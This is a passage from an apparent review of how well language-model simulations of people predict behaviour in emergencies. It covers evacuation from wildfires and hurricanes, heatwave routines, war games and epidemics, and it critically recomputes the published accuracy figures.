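The rankings were better than the predictions behind them. The distribution of answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of the twins said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of residents. The twins also claimed to know more than residents did. Only 4% said they knew nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighborhood, compared with 56% of real people. An evacuation simulated with twins like these might overstate how many people know where the shelters are.

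One question, whether people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, had an exact match in the 2025 survey. Every twin with a usable earlier answer repeated it, so the simulation predicted that 64% had opened a window, when 37.5% actually had. Copying earlier answers works well in quiet times. Across 44 questions that the survey repeated, average answers ranked almost the same in 2025 and 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In a crisis, though, copying amounts to a forecast of no change, which a simulation is supposed to improve on.

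Questions about windows, buses and local shops also have little to do with emergencies. The question closest to personal danger was about fear of deportation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins averaged 0.02 and the residents averaged 0.16. This is only one question, but this type of error would matter if simulated people underestimate threats that only some groups face.

Verasight also fixed its forecasts for the 2026 Senate elections five weeks before the vote. Its simulated polls missed the margins by more than polling averages did, and they leaned 5.7 points too far toward Republicans, compared with 3.8 for the averages. They picked 9 of the 14 winners, while the averages picked 10. The answers came from GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, so an outdated model doesn't explain the result. Verasight sells human surveys, so it gains from this result. Fixing the forecasts early prevented it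 from adjusting them later, but another company might have built a better simulation.

Disaster researchers could copy the design. Forecasters usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, so researchers could register a simulated evacuation before it arrives and later score it against phone records. The result would show whether a simulation transfers from past hurricanes to a new one, but not whether it works for a new type of hazard.

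### Invented crises

Military planners have long run war games, in which players act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. Researchers can give the same game to people and to models.

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams of national-security experts and to language models simulating such teams. The experts and the models broadly agreed on the general course of action but differed on particular moves, and the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models wrote out a team's discussion before deciding, the simulated players were unrealistically harmonious. The models are now several generations old, so these results may not describe current systems.

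The two faults would matter in any emergency exercise. Officials hold exercises partly to find out where the fire department and the hospital disagree, and they would not learn that from a simulation in which everyone gets along.

A model cannot have read the outcome of an invented crisis, but it may have read about the subject. Commentators had written about a possible war between the United States and China for years, so a model could draw on many opinions about what each side should do. Once the researchers publish the scenario and the human answers, later models may have read those too.

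The human side of the comparison also has a weakness, because the experts in a war game are in no danger. Huang's hurricane studies showed that people respond differently to imagined and real storms. Even a simulation that perfectly matched the players' behavior in an invented flood might therefore not predict how people would behave in a real one.

### Whether old values predict new reactions

These tests all bear on an older debate in political science. One side holds that people apply a few core values, such as freedom or protection from harm, to whatever issue comes up. If so, a model trained before a crisis already contains most of what it needs to predict their reactions. The other side holds that people mostly adopt the positions of party leaders, who combine policies to keep a coalition together. In that case, the public's reaction to a new issue isn't settled until the leaders take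 a position, and a simulation would have to predict that position first.

Kozlowski and colleagues take their result as support for the view that people's values shaped the partisan split over COVID-19. GPT-3 predicted which side would resist masks and mandates even though its training data included no politicians' statements about the disease. The researchers accept that Trump's early remarks playing down the need for drastic measures may have helped establish the split, but they think the remarks matched a tendency his supporters already had.

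GPT-3's success is weaker evidence about voters than it looks, because the model's training text included decades of argument by party leaders. If conservatives distrust health agencies partly because politicians taught them to, GPT-3 would have learned to reproduce that distrust. Its success shows that the direction of the division was predictable from earlier public debate, but not that voters would have divided the same way if their leaders had all said the same thing in January 2020. The weak division in the first surveys fits the view that leaders mattered. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest another reading, in which a small initial difference in values grew as politicians and the public reinforced each other.

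They also suggest that a model's errors can mark the points where history took a surprising turn. GPT-3's fearful conservatives, for instance, might show how the pandemic could have gone if leaders had presented the virus as a foreign threat. But some errors may be simple mistakes, as they acknowledge, and a planner cannot tell the two kinds apart before the event.

Newer evidence suggests that simulations capture lasting differences between groups better than they capture change. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models reproduce surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025. The simulated answers changed little from year to year, while the real ones shifted. The simulated answers matched the real ones poorly both before and after the models' training cutoffs, so having training data from the survey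 period did not help.

Verasight's Senate forecasts support the same conclusion. They usually got the direction of differences between groups right, but their largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose past loyalties are the least useful for predicting their votes. The failure to predict differences between conservatives and liberals in Baltimore is weaker evidence, because the two groups barely differed on such local questions and even two halves of the real sample agreed poorly.

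Values probably matter most in crises that last long enough to become political. Americans argued about masks for months, with party leaders on both sides. A family under an evacuation order has only hours to decide, and in Huang's review the best predictors of leaving were the official warning and the sight of neighbors packing. GPT-3's success with COVID-19 opinions is therefore a poor guide to how well a simulation would predict behavior in an evacuation.

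## Predicting who evacuates from wildfires and hurricanes

Surveys taken after wildfires and hurricanes record what each household knew, what it feared and whether it left. Researchers can give a language model everything in a household's record except the decision, then compare the model's prediction with what the household did. Because people made these decisions in real danger, the tests are closer to a planner's problem than opinion polls or war games are. Models predict fairly well when they have examples from the same disaster, but they can be much less accurate in another state. The best results also depend on survey answers that nobody could have collected before the event.

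### From survey answers to "leave" or "stay"

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLARE, the most detailed wildfire system. FLARE follows Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model. Suppose a Colorado retiree named Walter Greene fills in a survey five months after a fire. He writes that he saw smoke, that officials had not ordered his street to evacuate, and that his wife walks with difficulty after a stroke. FLARE uses five steps to turn his answers into a prediction of whether he evacuated.

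1. **Choose the relevant answers.** Past surveys asked people how likely they had thought injury, death, damage to their home and damage to their neighborhood. For each of these four perceptions Y, FLARE fits a regression on all the other answers X: Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ + ε, where ε is the error. It keeps the answers with the largest weights w until they make up a set share of the total. If the weights were 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share were 80%, it would keep the first two.
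2. **Choose a line of reasoning.** Pairing a threat to people (injury or death) with a risk to property (home or neighborhood) gives four possible lines. In training, FLARE tries all four several times on each household and notes which one most often leads to the right decision. An ordinary classifier learns to make this choice from the survey answers. For Walter it picks injury and home.
3. **Infer what he felt.** The language model writes a short summary of how threatened Walter felt and scores each perception from 1 to 5. To keep the scores consistent, FLARE shows it the two most similar summaries from households whose real scores are known.
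4. **Fill in a template.** The summaries go into a fixed outline for step-by-step reasoning, along with facts about his situation, such as the missing evacuation order.
5. **Add past mistakes.** Whenever FLARE gets a household wrong in training, it stores the faulty reasoning, tells the model what the household really did and has it write a new explanation. For Walter it retrieves the stored cases most like his.

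The final prompt might read:

> A resident answered a survey after a wildfire. He thought injury was possible and expected some damage to his home. He was outside the evacuation area. His wife has trouble walking. In two similar cases, an earlier prediction was wrong because the household left early to help someone who moved slowly. Reason step by step, then answer YES if he evacuated or NO if he stayed.

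FLARE records "leave" if the model answers YES. The fifth step, which Chen and colleagues call reinforcement learning, adds past mistakes to the prompt without changing the language model itself.

A language model has a clear advantage over a regression here because it can use the sentence about the stroke. Its weak point is the third step, estimating perceived risk. Perceived risk is worth estimating because the papers reviewed in *Evacuation from Natural Disasters* consistently link it to leaving. But when residents had rated their risk at 5, the model usually guessed 3, and the decisions of people with extreme views depend most on those views. Simulated people also tend to act on their beliefs too consistently, as Li and Ji found with climate beliefs, so a wrong guess about Walter's fear could easily lead to a wrong prediction about whether he left.

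### FLARE on three wildfires

Chen and colleagues used surveys from three fires.

| Fire | Responses | Share who left | Time from fire to survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carr, California, 2018 | 284 or 500 | 89.4% | about 8 months |
| Kincade, California, 2019 | 270 | 81.4% | 12 to 15 months |
| Marshall, Colorado, 2021 | 334 | 54.2% | about 5 months |

Both figures are for the Carr sample. The paper's main test pools the three surveys and compares FLARE with other methods, including a hybrid choice model, which is a statistical model built on the same behavioral theory. The hybrid model treats perceived threat and risk as hidden quantities and estimates how they affect the decision to evacuate. Chen and colleagues report that FLARE improves on such models by an average of 20.47%.

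The published scores leave some doubt about the size of that gain. A method's accuracy depends on the share s of people in the test who stayed:

accuracy = (share of stayers found) × s + (share of leavers found) × (1 − s)

GPT-4o without FLARE's steps correctly identified 31% of the people who stayed and 82% of those who left, with an overall accuracy of 73.8%. These figures imply that about 16% of the people in its test had stayed. The same calculation gives about 29% for FLARE and 35% for the hybrid choice model, so the methods seem to have been tested on different samples. The last column below gives the estimated accuracy, based on these shares, of predicting that everyone in each sample left.

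| Method | Accuracy | Stayers found | "Everyone leaves" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 89.5% | 75% | 71% |
| FLARE with GPT-4o | 81.6% | 95.5% | 71% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 73.5% | 55% | 66% |
| Hybrid choice model | 73.2% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.8% | 31% | 84% |

FLARE beats the simple forecast by 11 to 18 points, and the hybrid choice model beats that forecast by about 8. So FLARE is probably better, though by less than a direct comparison of accuracies suggests. GPT-4o alone looks as good as the older methods on accuracy but does worse than assuming that everyone leaves. When it predicted that someone had stayed, it was right only 24% of the time. An emergency office that used it to choose streets for a second visit would miss most of the people still at home and visit many empty houses.

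GPT-4o's difficulty identifying people who stayed varied by fire. On the Marshall fire alone, where almost half of the respondents stayed, it correctly identified 81% of them, compared with 49% on the Kincade fire.

The test was also small. Chen and colleagues say they held back 20% of the pooled surveys for testing, which would be at least 177 households, but FLARE's scores fit a sample of 76. Removing the memory of past mistakes lowered FLARE's accuracy with GPT-4o from 81.6% to 74.0%, and removing the inferred perceptions lowered it to 76.8%. In a sample of 76, those drops amount to about six and four households, respectively.

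A bigger problem for planners is that respondents described their fears and the warnings they had received months after they had left or stayed, and some may have remembered the fire as more frightening because they fled from it. Before a fire, an emergency office might know Walter's age and address, but it would not know that he was going to see smoke or how much it would worry him. FLARE's accuracy therefore measures how well a model can reconstruct a decision from a detailed account of it, which is easier than forecasting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that memories may be faulty and that their data lack information about shelters and alternative routes.

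### From one fire to another

In FLARE's hardest test, it used Claude 3.5 and data from the Marshall fire to predict who would evacuate from the Kincade fire. It was right 76.5% of the time. A random forest trained on the same data predicted that everybody would leave and was right 80% of the time.

Accuracy alone would favor the random forest. FLARE's published rates correspond to these counts:

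| | Predicted to leave | Predicted to stay |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 49 | 17 |
| Stayed | 2 | 13 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) summarizes all four cells. With "leave" as the positive answer, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP is the number of correct "leave" predictions, TN the number of correct "stay" predictions, FP the number of people wrongly predicted to leave and FN the number wrongly predicted to stay. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast unrelated to the outcome scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. For FLARE the result is

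(49 × 13 − 2 × 17) / √(51 × 66 × 15 × 30) ≈ 0.49

The random forest scores 0 by convention, because a forecast that never says "stay" makes the formula divide zero by zero.

By this measure, FLARE learned something from the Marshall fire that carried over to California. But it badly underestimated how many people would leave, predicting 51 of the 81 (63%) when 66 (81%) did. If a county relied on a prediction this far off for a town of 20,000 households, about 3,700 more households would evacuate than it had prepared for. FLARE's estimate was probably too low because it had learned from a fire in which many more people stayed.

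FLARE did better in the other direction. After learning from the Kincade fire, it was right about 87% of the Marshall respondents, close to the 91% it reached after learning from other people in the Marshall fire. For Kincade respondents, it reached 76.5% after learning from Marshall and 92.6% after learning from other people in the Kincade fire. Two fires are too few to say which result is typical. Both were fast suburban or semi-rural fires in the western United States, so neither direction tests a new kind of hazard. The University of Florida's *Multi-university AI research may revolutionize wildfire evacuation* describes a follow-up project to extend the behavioral theory to public safety officials as well as residents and to use the resulting agents in evacuation simulations.

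### From Florida and Texas to Georgia

A similar test with hurricanes involved a larger shift in behavior. In December 2017, a few months after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, 822 people in Texas, Florida and Georgia answered a survey about whether they had evacuated. *PASM* (Qian and Dong, 2026) used the survey to test whether methods fitted on Florida and Texas could predict decisions in Georgia. It reports that 33% of respondents in Florida and Texas had evacuated, compared with 70% in Georgia.

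When evacuation rates differ this much between states, accuracy is nearly useless for comparing places. A forecast that everyone stays is right 67% of the time in Florida and Texas but 30% of the time in Georgia, where a forecast that everyone leaves is right 70% of the time. Both forecasts have an MCC of 0 in all three states.

Qian and Dong compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model which was given each household's answers as text, with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They also built a hybrid that sorts households into clusters and searches for short formulas to predict each cluster's decisions, using a language model to suggest possible formulas. A small neural network then sets the weight of each formula for a given household. They adjusted the hybrid to Georgia using data from 100 households there.

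| Method | MCC in Georgia | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with 100 Georgia households | 0.607 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.434 | 69.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.404 | 69.2% |

The hybrid's lead may come from only two households. Every accuracy in this comparison is a multiple of 1/26, and the MCC scores fit a test of 26 households in which 13 left and 13 stayed. If so, the hybrid predicted 20 households correctly and each of the others 18. All six of the hybrid's mistakes would have been in the same direction, so its predicted number of evacuees would have been off by six out of 26 even though it had the best MCC. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini had an MCC of 0.571 in Georgia after seeing 100 households from Florida and none from Georgia, nearly as good as the hybrid.

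The local cases clearly mattered to the hybrid, although most of the benefit came from the first 50.

| Georgia households used | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC of the hybrid | 0.426 | 0.488 | 0.548 | 0.566 | 0.607 |

Fifty interviews cost little, but they have to be with people who have already decided whether to leave. A county could interview households that went through its last hurricane to prepare for the next one, but it would have no such households to interview before its first chemical leak.

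A second obstacle to using the hybrid in advance is that it relies on the share of people in a household's ZIP code who evacuated. Nobody knows that share until the evacuation is over, and it is more or less what the planner wanted to predict. For the youngest cluster, the formula adds the share to the number of times someone asked the household to evacuate. The most widely used formula multiplies the share by about 15 and subtracts the logarithm of the respondent's age. Both formulas are consistent with Huang's finding that people tend to leave when their neighbors do.

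### Why similar households decided differently

Qian and Dong estimated that households in Georgia were often more likely to evacuate than households in Florida and Texas with the same recorded traits, such as age and income, by as much as 30 to 45 percentage points. For some profiles, Georgians were less likely to leave. A single formula based only on these traits would make the same prediction in all three states, so it would miss these differences.

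The scores after training on 100 Florida households show the same break at the Georgia border:

| MCC when tested in | Florida | Texas | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.571 |
| XGBoost | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.325 |

To check whether the gap arose because Georgians saw the same storm as more dangerous, Qian and Dong gave the methods each respondent's own rating of the risk. GPT-5-mini's score in Georgia rose from 0.571 to 0.629 and XGBoost's from 0.325 to 0.349, so most of the gap remained. Qian and Dong suggest that past hurricanes, state policies, media coverage and local norms may explain why people who felt equally at risk acted differently, but the survey cannot separate these causes.

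Sampling differences may explain part of the gap. According to *Experience, risk, warnings, and demographics* (2019), the survey's original analysis, the Florida and Texas respondents came from whole counties that had evacuations, whereas the Georgia respondents came from 27 evacuated ZIP codes. A county can include many homes far from the water, so the Georgia households may have been closer to the danger on average. If so, they had more reason to leave than Florida households with the same ages, incomes and fears. Wong, Shaheen and Walker also found that location within Florida helped predict who evacuated, alongside evacuation orders, housing type and worries about the storm.

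GPT-5-mini's results in Georgia also fit this explanation. It did worse there after training on 100 Georgians (0.295) than after training on 100 Floridians (0.571). Qian and Dong conclude that Georgia contains several groups with different habits, and that 100 people were too few to represent them all. The survey may also have left out something that mattered in Georgia, such as the height of the house above sea level, and no amount of local training can make up for a missing variable. Because the tests were so small, chance may account for some of the difference.

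Listing a household's traits in a persona is not enough to predict what the household will do, because the effect of those traits depends on the place. Some researchers are responding by collecting local data first. The R-SEAT Center is surveying households in the rural Florida Panhandle and will build its simulated evacuees from their answers. The federally funded project, *Persona Based Hurricane Evacuation Travel Demand Analysis to Support Transportation Planning*, runs until March 2027.

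### Preparing for Hurricane Milton

Most households prepare for a hurricane even if they never evacuate. Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, tested whether a model could predict those preparations. They had surveyed 946 Florida residents in the weeks after Hurricane Milton struck in 2024. The model had to predict answers to 16 questions, none of which was about whether people evacuated. Half were about ordinary life, such as how rushed people felt, and half were about the hurricane, including when people began to prepare, how long it took and how stressful it was.

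Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the answers of 189 respondents from background details such as age, income, housing and past hurricane experience. In some versions, it also received information from the other 757 respondents. The errors below are average distances on a five-point scale.

| Information given to the model | Everyday questions | Hurricane questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background details only | 0.999 | 1.159 | 1.060 |
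| Plus five random respondents | 0.984 | 1.117 | 1.031 |
| Plus the most similar respondents | 1.081 | 1.123 | 1.097 |
| Plus statistics organized by theory | 0.949 | 1.067 | 0.993 |

For the last version, Wang and colleagues arranged the survey questions in the order that Protection Motivation Theory suggests, from daily time pressure to the disruption caused by the storm. They gave the model the share of earlier respondents who chose each answer, both overall and among people who had particular traits or had given particular answers to earlier questions. This reduced the error by about 6%. Having the model work through the theory one stage at a time was less accurate (1.030), because a mistake at one stage carried over to the next.

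An error of about one level is large on a five-point scale. It is equivalent to being off by one answer about stress on every question for every person. The hurricane questions were harder in every version, since the answers depend on fear, experience and local risk, which a list of background details mostly leaves out. All the versions used the same language model, so the scores do not show whether a simple table of averages would have done as well.

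A second set of tests did include ordinary statistical methods. Wang and colleagues deleted some of the survey answers and used each method to fill them in. On the hurricane questions, a method based on random forests had a lower error than their best language-model method in three of four tests. The language-model method had the lower error in the fourth, 1.439 compared with 1.496. In that test, they deleted every hurricane answer from people with several vulnerabilities, as might happen if a storm displaced those people and interviewers couldn't reach them.

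People counted as more vulnerable if at least two of four descriptions applied to them: low income, minority, renter, or in poor health. In one test, a version of the model had an average bias of zero on the hurricane questions, but only because two errors canceled out. It put the answers of 47 less vulnerable people 0.34 levels too high and those of 39 more vulnerable people 0.41 levels too low. The version designed to help vulnerable people reduced the first error to 0.23 but increased the second to 0.46. On questions about stress and disruption, answers that are too low would probably make the storm look easier on poor and disabled residents than it was.

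Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage Simulation of Residents' Disaster Risk Perception and Decision-Making Behavior*, ran 5,864 simulated scenarios about preparing for a flood and found patterns close to human answers. They had first adjusted their agents to fit a survey of 1,500 people, so some of the agreement came from that adjustment rather than from prediction.

### Differences between groups

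Planners also want to know which groups are likely to stay behind. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) had GPT-4o write 100 personas for each of several genders, ethnic groups and political views. An agent playing each persona then received a message that its neighborhood might flood within 24 hours and chose whether to evacuate.

In all three comparisons where several human studies agreed, the simulated groups differed in the same direction as real ones. Female agents evacuated more often than male agents, White agents more often than Hispanic agents, and liberal agents more often than conservative agents. Some of the reasons the agents gave had also appeared in research on people. Sixteen female agents and two male agents mentioned children or pets, and conservative agents were four times as likely as liberal agents to write that the danger was not immediate.

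The sizes of the differences are much less believable. Nearly all the conservative agents stayed home. After Hurricane Irma, researchers found that Trump voters were less likely than Clinton voters to have evacuated, but many still left. Li and colleagues call the simulated differences "markedly amplified", though they say they could not compare sizes directly because no human study had used the same flood scenario. They could check only differences that human research had already established, so the comparison would not reveal a difference that exists only in GPT-4o's simulations.

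The overall evacuation rate also depended on which trait the persona mentioned. About 73% of the agents described by gender left, and 74% of those described by ethnicity, but only 39% of those described by politics. These rates cannot all be right for one population, because the same people have a gender, an ethnicity and political views. The agents seem to have acted as if the one trait in their description explained everything about them. Such traits predict real people's evacuation decisions less well. In the Harvey and Irma survey, younger adults and people living with children were more likely to leave, but when the analysis considered several influences together, the factors that remained important were evacuation orders, perceived risk and the behavior of others.

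Much of the exaggeration seems to come from how Li and colleagues prepared the personas. Before the flood message, they had GPT-4o describe each person's background and how likely they would be to evacuate in an emergency. The model could therefore write a stereotype into the persona and then follow it. When the researchers left out the question about evacuation, the differences by gender and ethnicity were no longer statistically significant, although real differences exist in both. A planner would exaggerate the gap between men and women by including the question, and might conclude that there was no gap after leaving it out.

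## How much daily life changes in a heatwave

Few people evacuate in a heatwave. Most still go to work and cook dinner, but they may skip a walk or spend the afternoon near a fan. Xia and colleagues measured such changes during a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024 and compared them with the changes in two simulated populations, whereas most studies compare only behavior on the crisis day.

### Agents with and without a normal routine

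Both populations ran on AgentSociety, an open platform for simulating cities with generative agents. The paper does not name the language model behind them. In the original version, an agent's needs determine what it does during the day. Each agent has separate scores for hunger, energy, safety and social contact, which fall over time. When a score drops below a threshold, the agent plans something to restore it, such as a meal. A heat warning can also trigger the model to reassess the agent's current plan.

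For the second version, Xia and colleagues gave the agents real data. They created 369 agents across 41 census tracts, with homes and workplaces on a map of central Philadelphia and personal details from the American Community Survey. They sorted the agents into nine groups by employment, disability and children at home. Each group's routine came from weekday diaries in the 2023 American Time Use Survey, in which people list everything they did over 24 hours. From the diaries, the researchers estimated

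p(aₜ | aₜ₋₁, t, g)

which is the probability that someone in group g does activity a at time t, given what they were doing 15 minutes earlier. A program used these probabilities to generate typical days, and each agent's memory held the resulting chance of every activity at every hour. For an invented office worker, a prompt might read roughly:

> It is 2 p.m. on a weekday. It is 97°F and a heat warning is in effect. You work in an office and have a young child. At this hour, people like you are usually working (70%), relaxing (10%) or doing housework (8%). You have been working since 10 a.m. Follow your usual routine unless you have an urgent need or special circumstances. What do you do next?

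The instructions rank consistency with typical behavior as the most important factor and discourage repeating the activities of the past four hours. A second call to the model checks the plan. For example, if an office worker is still at home, a plan to work has to include the commute.

The researchers tested both versions against a household survey they had kept out of the simulation. During a series of official heat warnings, 603 adults in the Philadelphia area reported how they had spent 24 hours.

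| | Needs only | With census data and diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real routines, normal day | 0.528 | 0.912 |
| Correlation with the survey, heatwave day | 0.349 | 0.836 |
| Size of the change, as a share of the measured change | 20.6% | 46.4% |

### Which activities changed

The appendix gives the average change in the share of the day that people spent on each activity. Multiplied by the 1,440 minutes in a day, the changes are:

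| Minutes per day | Survey | Agents with diaries | Needs-only agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping and eating | −149 | −96 | +55 |
| Leisure | +66 | +53 | +2 |
| Health | +65 | +9 | 0 |
| Household tasks | +60 | +7 | 0 |
| Work or study | +29 | −6 | −46 |
| Errands and caregiving | +8 | +8 | −12 |
| Travel and other | −15 | +24 | 0 |

The agents with diaries reproduced much of the fall in sleeping and eating and most of the rise in leisure. They showed almost none of the extra time spent on health and household tasks, and their work and travel changed in the wrong direction.

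The 20.6% figure greatly understates how badly the needs-only agents did, because about 112 of the 114 minutes in their column were changes in the wrong direction. Even on a normal day, these agents spent most of their time on biological needs and hardly worked.

### How much the routines explain

The normal-day correlation of 0.912 mainly shows that agents followed the routines they were given, as instructed. Xia and colleagues describe this comparison as a test of whether the system preserves routines. The same routines must also account for much of the heatwave correlation of 0.836, since even a copy of a normal day can score highly on this measure.

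Scoring the diaries themselves against the heatwave survey, with no agents involved, would show how much daily life changed. The researchers do not report this comparison, but it can be estimated from their appendix. The average difference between the diaries and the survey was 0.0816. If the researchers averaged it hour by hour, as seems likely from the other figures, this is also the mean absolute error of a forecast that the heatwave changes nothing. The agents with diaries had an error of 0.0805, about 1% lower than that forecast. They beat it for three of the five groups in the survey and did worse for unemployed people and for employed people without children.

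This comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because the no-change forecast starts from real diaries, while the agents' simulated normal day was already off by 0.055. The agents with diaries do better when scored only on the changes in the table above. On average, they missed the measured change in an activity by 35 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for the no-change forecast and 72 for the needs-only agents. So they had some success predicting which activities would grow or shrink, but their hour-by-hour schedule for the heatwave was barely more accurate than last year's diaries.

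Chance may also account for some of the 46.4%, since the measure counts every difference between two simulated days as a response. Suppose a group has 41 agents, each with a 20% chance of relaxing at 3 p.m. on both days. The typical difference between the days from chance alone is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 41) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percentage points in that hour. Running the normal day twice would show how much of the simulated response is noise. The fall in sleeping and eating and the rise in leisure are probably more than noise, because they appeared in all five groups.

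The improvement over the needs-only agents can't be attributed entirely to the data either, because the second version also had the rule against repetition and the check on plans. The rule against repetition might by itself have stopped agents from eating and sleeping all day.

The needs-only version was also easy to beat. Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, compared AgentSociety's ordinary days with location data from Paris and Shanghai. In greater Paris, agents tended to visit the right areas, but their activity often peaked 3 to 12 hours away from the real peak. In Shanghai, trip lengths were off by 8.7 kilometers on average, while two samples of real residents differed by 0.5 kilometers. Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), in *CityReal*, got much closer to Japan's national time-use survey by adjusting agents' instructions until the simulated population matched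 real statistics. With enough data, simulations seem able to reproduce ordinary days, but predicting how people will depart from them is harder.

### How much of the measured change was heat

Besides temperature, the survey and the diaries differ in their respondents, year and format. The diaries also appear to cover all of 2023, so the measured change includes any difference between July and the rest of the year, such as school holidays and longer evenings.

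Some of the changes look too large for heat alone. *XChoice*, a 2026 analysis of the American Time Use Survey, reports that people spent an average of 578 minutes a day on sleep and personal care. A fall of 149 minutes in sleeping and eating would be about a quarter of that, though the categories do not match exactly. Hot nights disturb sleep, but they probably do not shorten it by two and a half hours.

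Another problem is that the minutes gained in the survey column exceed the minutes lost by 63. They should cancel out, as they do for both sets of agents, because both days have 24 hours. The survey and the diaries must have counted time differently, perhaps because respondents could report two activities for the same hour. If the true response to the heat was smaller than the measured one, the agents may have underestimated it by less than the 46.4% implies.

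Xia and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember their day. Self-reports are accurate enough to show when most people work or sleep, but a 15-minute drop in travel time is too small to trust. An online survey also probably misses people who were in the hospital or had lost power, whose days may have changed most.

A study of Spanish phone records isolates the effect of heat better. Renninger and Cabrera (2026), in *Extreme heat reduces and reshapes urban mobility*, used the movements of about 13 million people from May to September in 2022 and 2023. In simplified form, their main model is

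log(trips) = district effect + date effect + β × extreme heat + error

The district effect removes lasting differences between places, and the date effect removes anything that affects the whole country on one day, such as a holiday. β then measures the effect of extreme heat, and a value of −0.10 means about 10% fewer trips.

When the heat index passed 40°C, trips to places people rarely visit fell by around 10% and trips to places they often visit fell by almost 2.5%. Trips to work or school barely changed. On the hottest afternoons, trips to rarely visited places fell by as much as 20%. Above 45°C, the richest group cut its frequent trips by as much as 10%, while the poorest group kept travelling to work and other regular destinations.

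Spain has less air conditioning than the United States, and its data count trips rather than minutes, so the numbers can't be applied directly to Philadelphia, but they help identify which of the agents' errors to take seriously. The agents' nearly steady working hours fit the Spanish pattern better than the survey's 29-minute increase does, so the survey may be partly wrong. The agents' extra 24 minutes of travel and other activities disagree with both sources. The Philadelphia groups were not based on income, so the study could not test whether poorer agents would keep commuting while richer ones stayed home.

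### Typhoons, hurricanes and blackouts

*ELLMob* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations of people's trips during Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Tokyo on a weekend in October 2019. The data were check-ins from 1,100 Twitter and Foursquare users, including two months from before the storm. The system has GPT-4o-mini summarize a person's habits and the constraints of the typhoon separately, then draft a day of trips and check it against both summaries. If the draft doesn't account for both, the model revises it, up to three times.

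The system came closer to the real check-ins than ten other methods did, but it identified only 59.3% of the people who made at least one trip during the typhoon. An emergency office using it to decide whom to warn would miss about four in ten of the people who go out. The test also left out an obvious baseline, a forecast that each person repeats a usual weekend. Because the data consist of posts, anyone who went out without posting appears to have stayed home.

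Without the checking step, the area covered by simulated visits shrank too much during the typhoon. Simulated people can therefore overreact to a disruption as well as underreact.

AgentSociety's developers had earlier tested 1,000 agents on Hurricane Dorian, using phone data from Columbia, South Carolina, for August 28 to September 5, 2019. Real and simulated trips both dipped and then recovered. The share of agents who traveled fell from 70–90% to about 30% on the days the developers labeled "landfall", August 31 to September 2. But those days were the Labor Day weekend, when many people do not commute, and Dorian did not reach land in the Carolinas until September 6. *EventOD* (2026), which models travel between places, dates the hurricane's disruption in the southeastern United States to August 31 through September 6. The recovery that the developers placed "after landfall", on September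 3 to 5, therefore happened during the disruption. A comparison with an ordinary holiday weekend might show that the real dip had little to do with the hurricane.

Simulations of other disruptions are supported by even less human evidence. *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations* (2025) adds sudden blackouts to a simulation of electricity customers and compares the simulated customers' choices with the ones they make when the power is on. It recommends further validation against real customers' decisions. *GenWorld* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sends a warning to a simulated Japanese city of 196,608 people and describes the exercise as a software check, not a calibrated forecast.

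### Too little change here, too much in experiments

In survey experiments, GPT-4 predicted that messages would have roughly twice their real effect, whereas the Philadelphia agents with diaries changed their behavior less than half as much as the survey measured. No study has tested why the errors are in opposite directions, so any explanation is conjecture.

The prompts may partly explain this. A simulated participant in an experiment reads a message and answers a question about it with little else to consider, whereas the Philadelphia agents were told to put their routine first. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the heatwave simulation with less weight on routine. The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the needs-only agents had no routine to follow and changed even less. Perhaps their days were already so full of eating and sleeping that they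 had little to rearrange.

Training text may matter too, because people write about fleeing a storm much more often than about doing laundry after dark to avoid the afternoon heat. A model trained on such text might exaggerate dramatic reactions and miss small ones. The shrunken trips in the Tokyo typhoon fit that idea, but they are only one case.

Xia and colleagues suspect that the agents lacked information about employers' schedules, household resources and indoor temperatures. They expect better predictions to require more data on how people adapt, not just stronger prompts.

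Halving GPT-4's estimates for messages would roughly correct them, but the same adjustment would reduce the change simulated by the Philadelphia agents to less than a quarter of the measured change.

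## How behavior shifts during an epidemic

In an epidemic, unlike a heatwave, people's behavior changes the danger they face. Staying home slows the spread of the disease, and the change in risk then affects whether people keep staying home. Most epidemic models either leave out this feedback or describe it with a formula that the modeler chose in advance. Since 2023, some researchers have instead used language models to simulate these decisions.

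### The loop between infections and behavior

The approach goes back to Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, who created a town, Dewberry Hollow, and a virus, Catasat. GPT-3.5 decided for each resident whether to go out. One simulated day runs as follows:

1. The program writes a prompt for every resident, with a name, an age, personality traits, an office job and any symptoms.
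2. It adds the news. Catasat spreads through the air, nobody knows how deadly it is, and a certain share of the town caught it yesterday.
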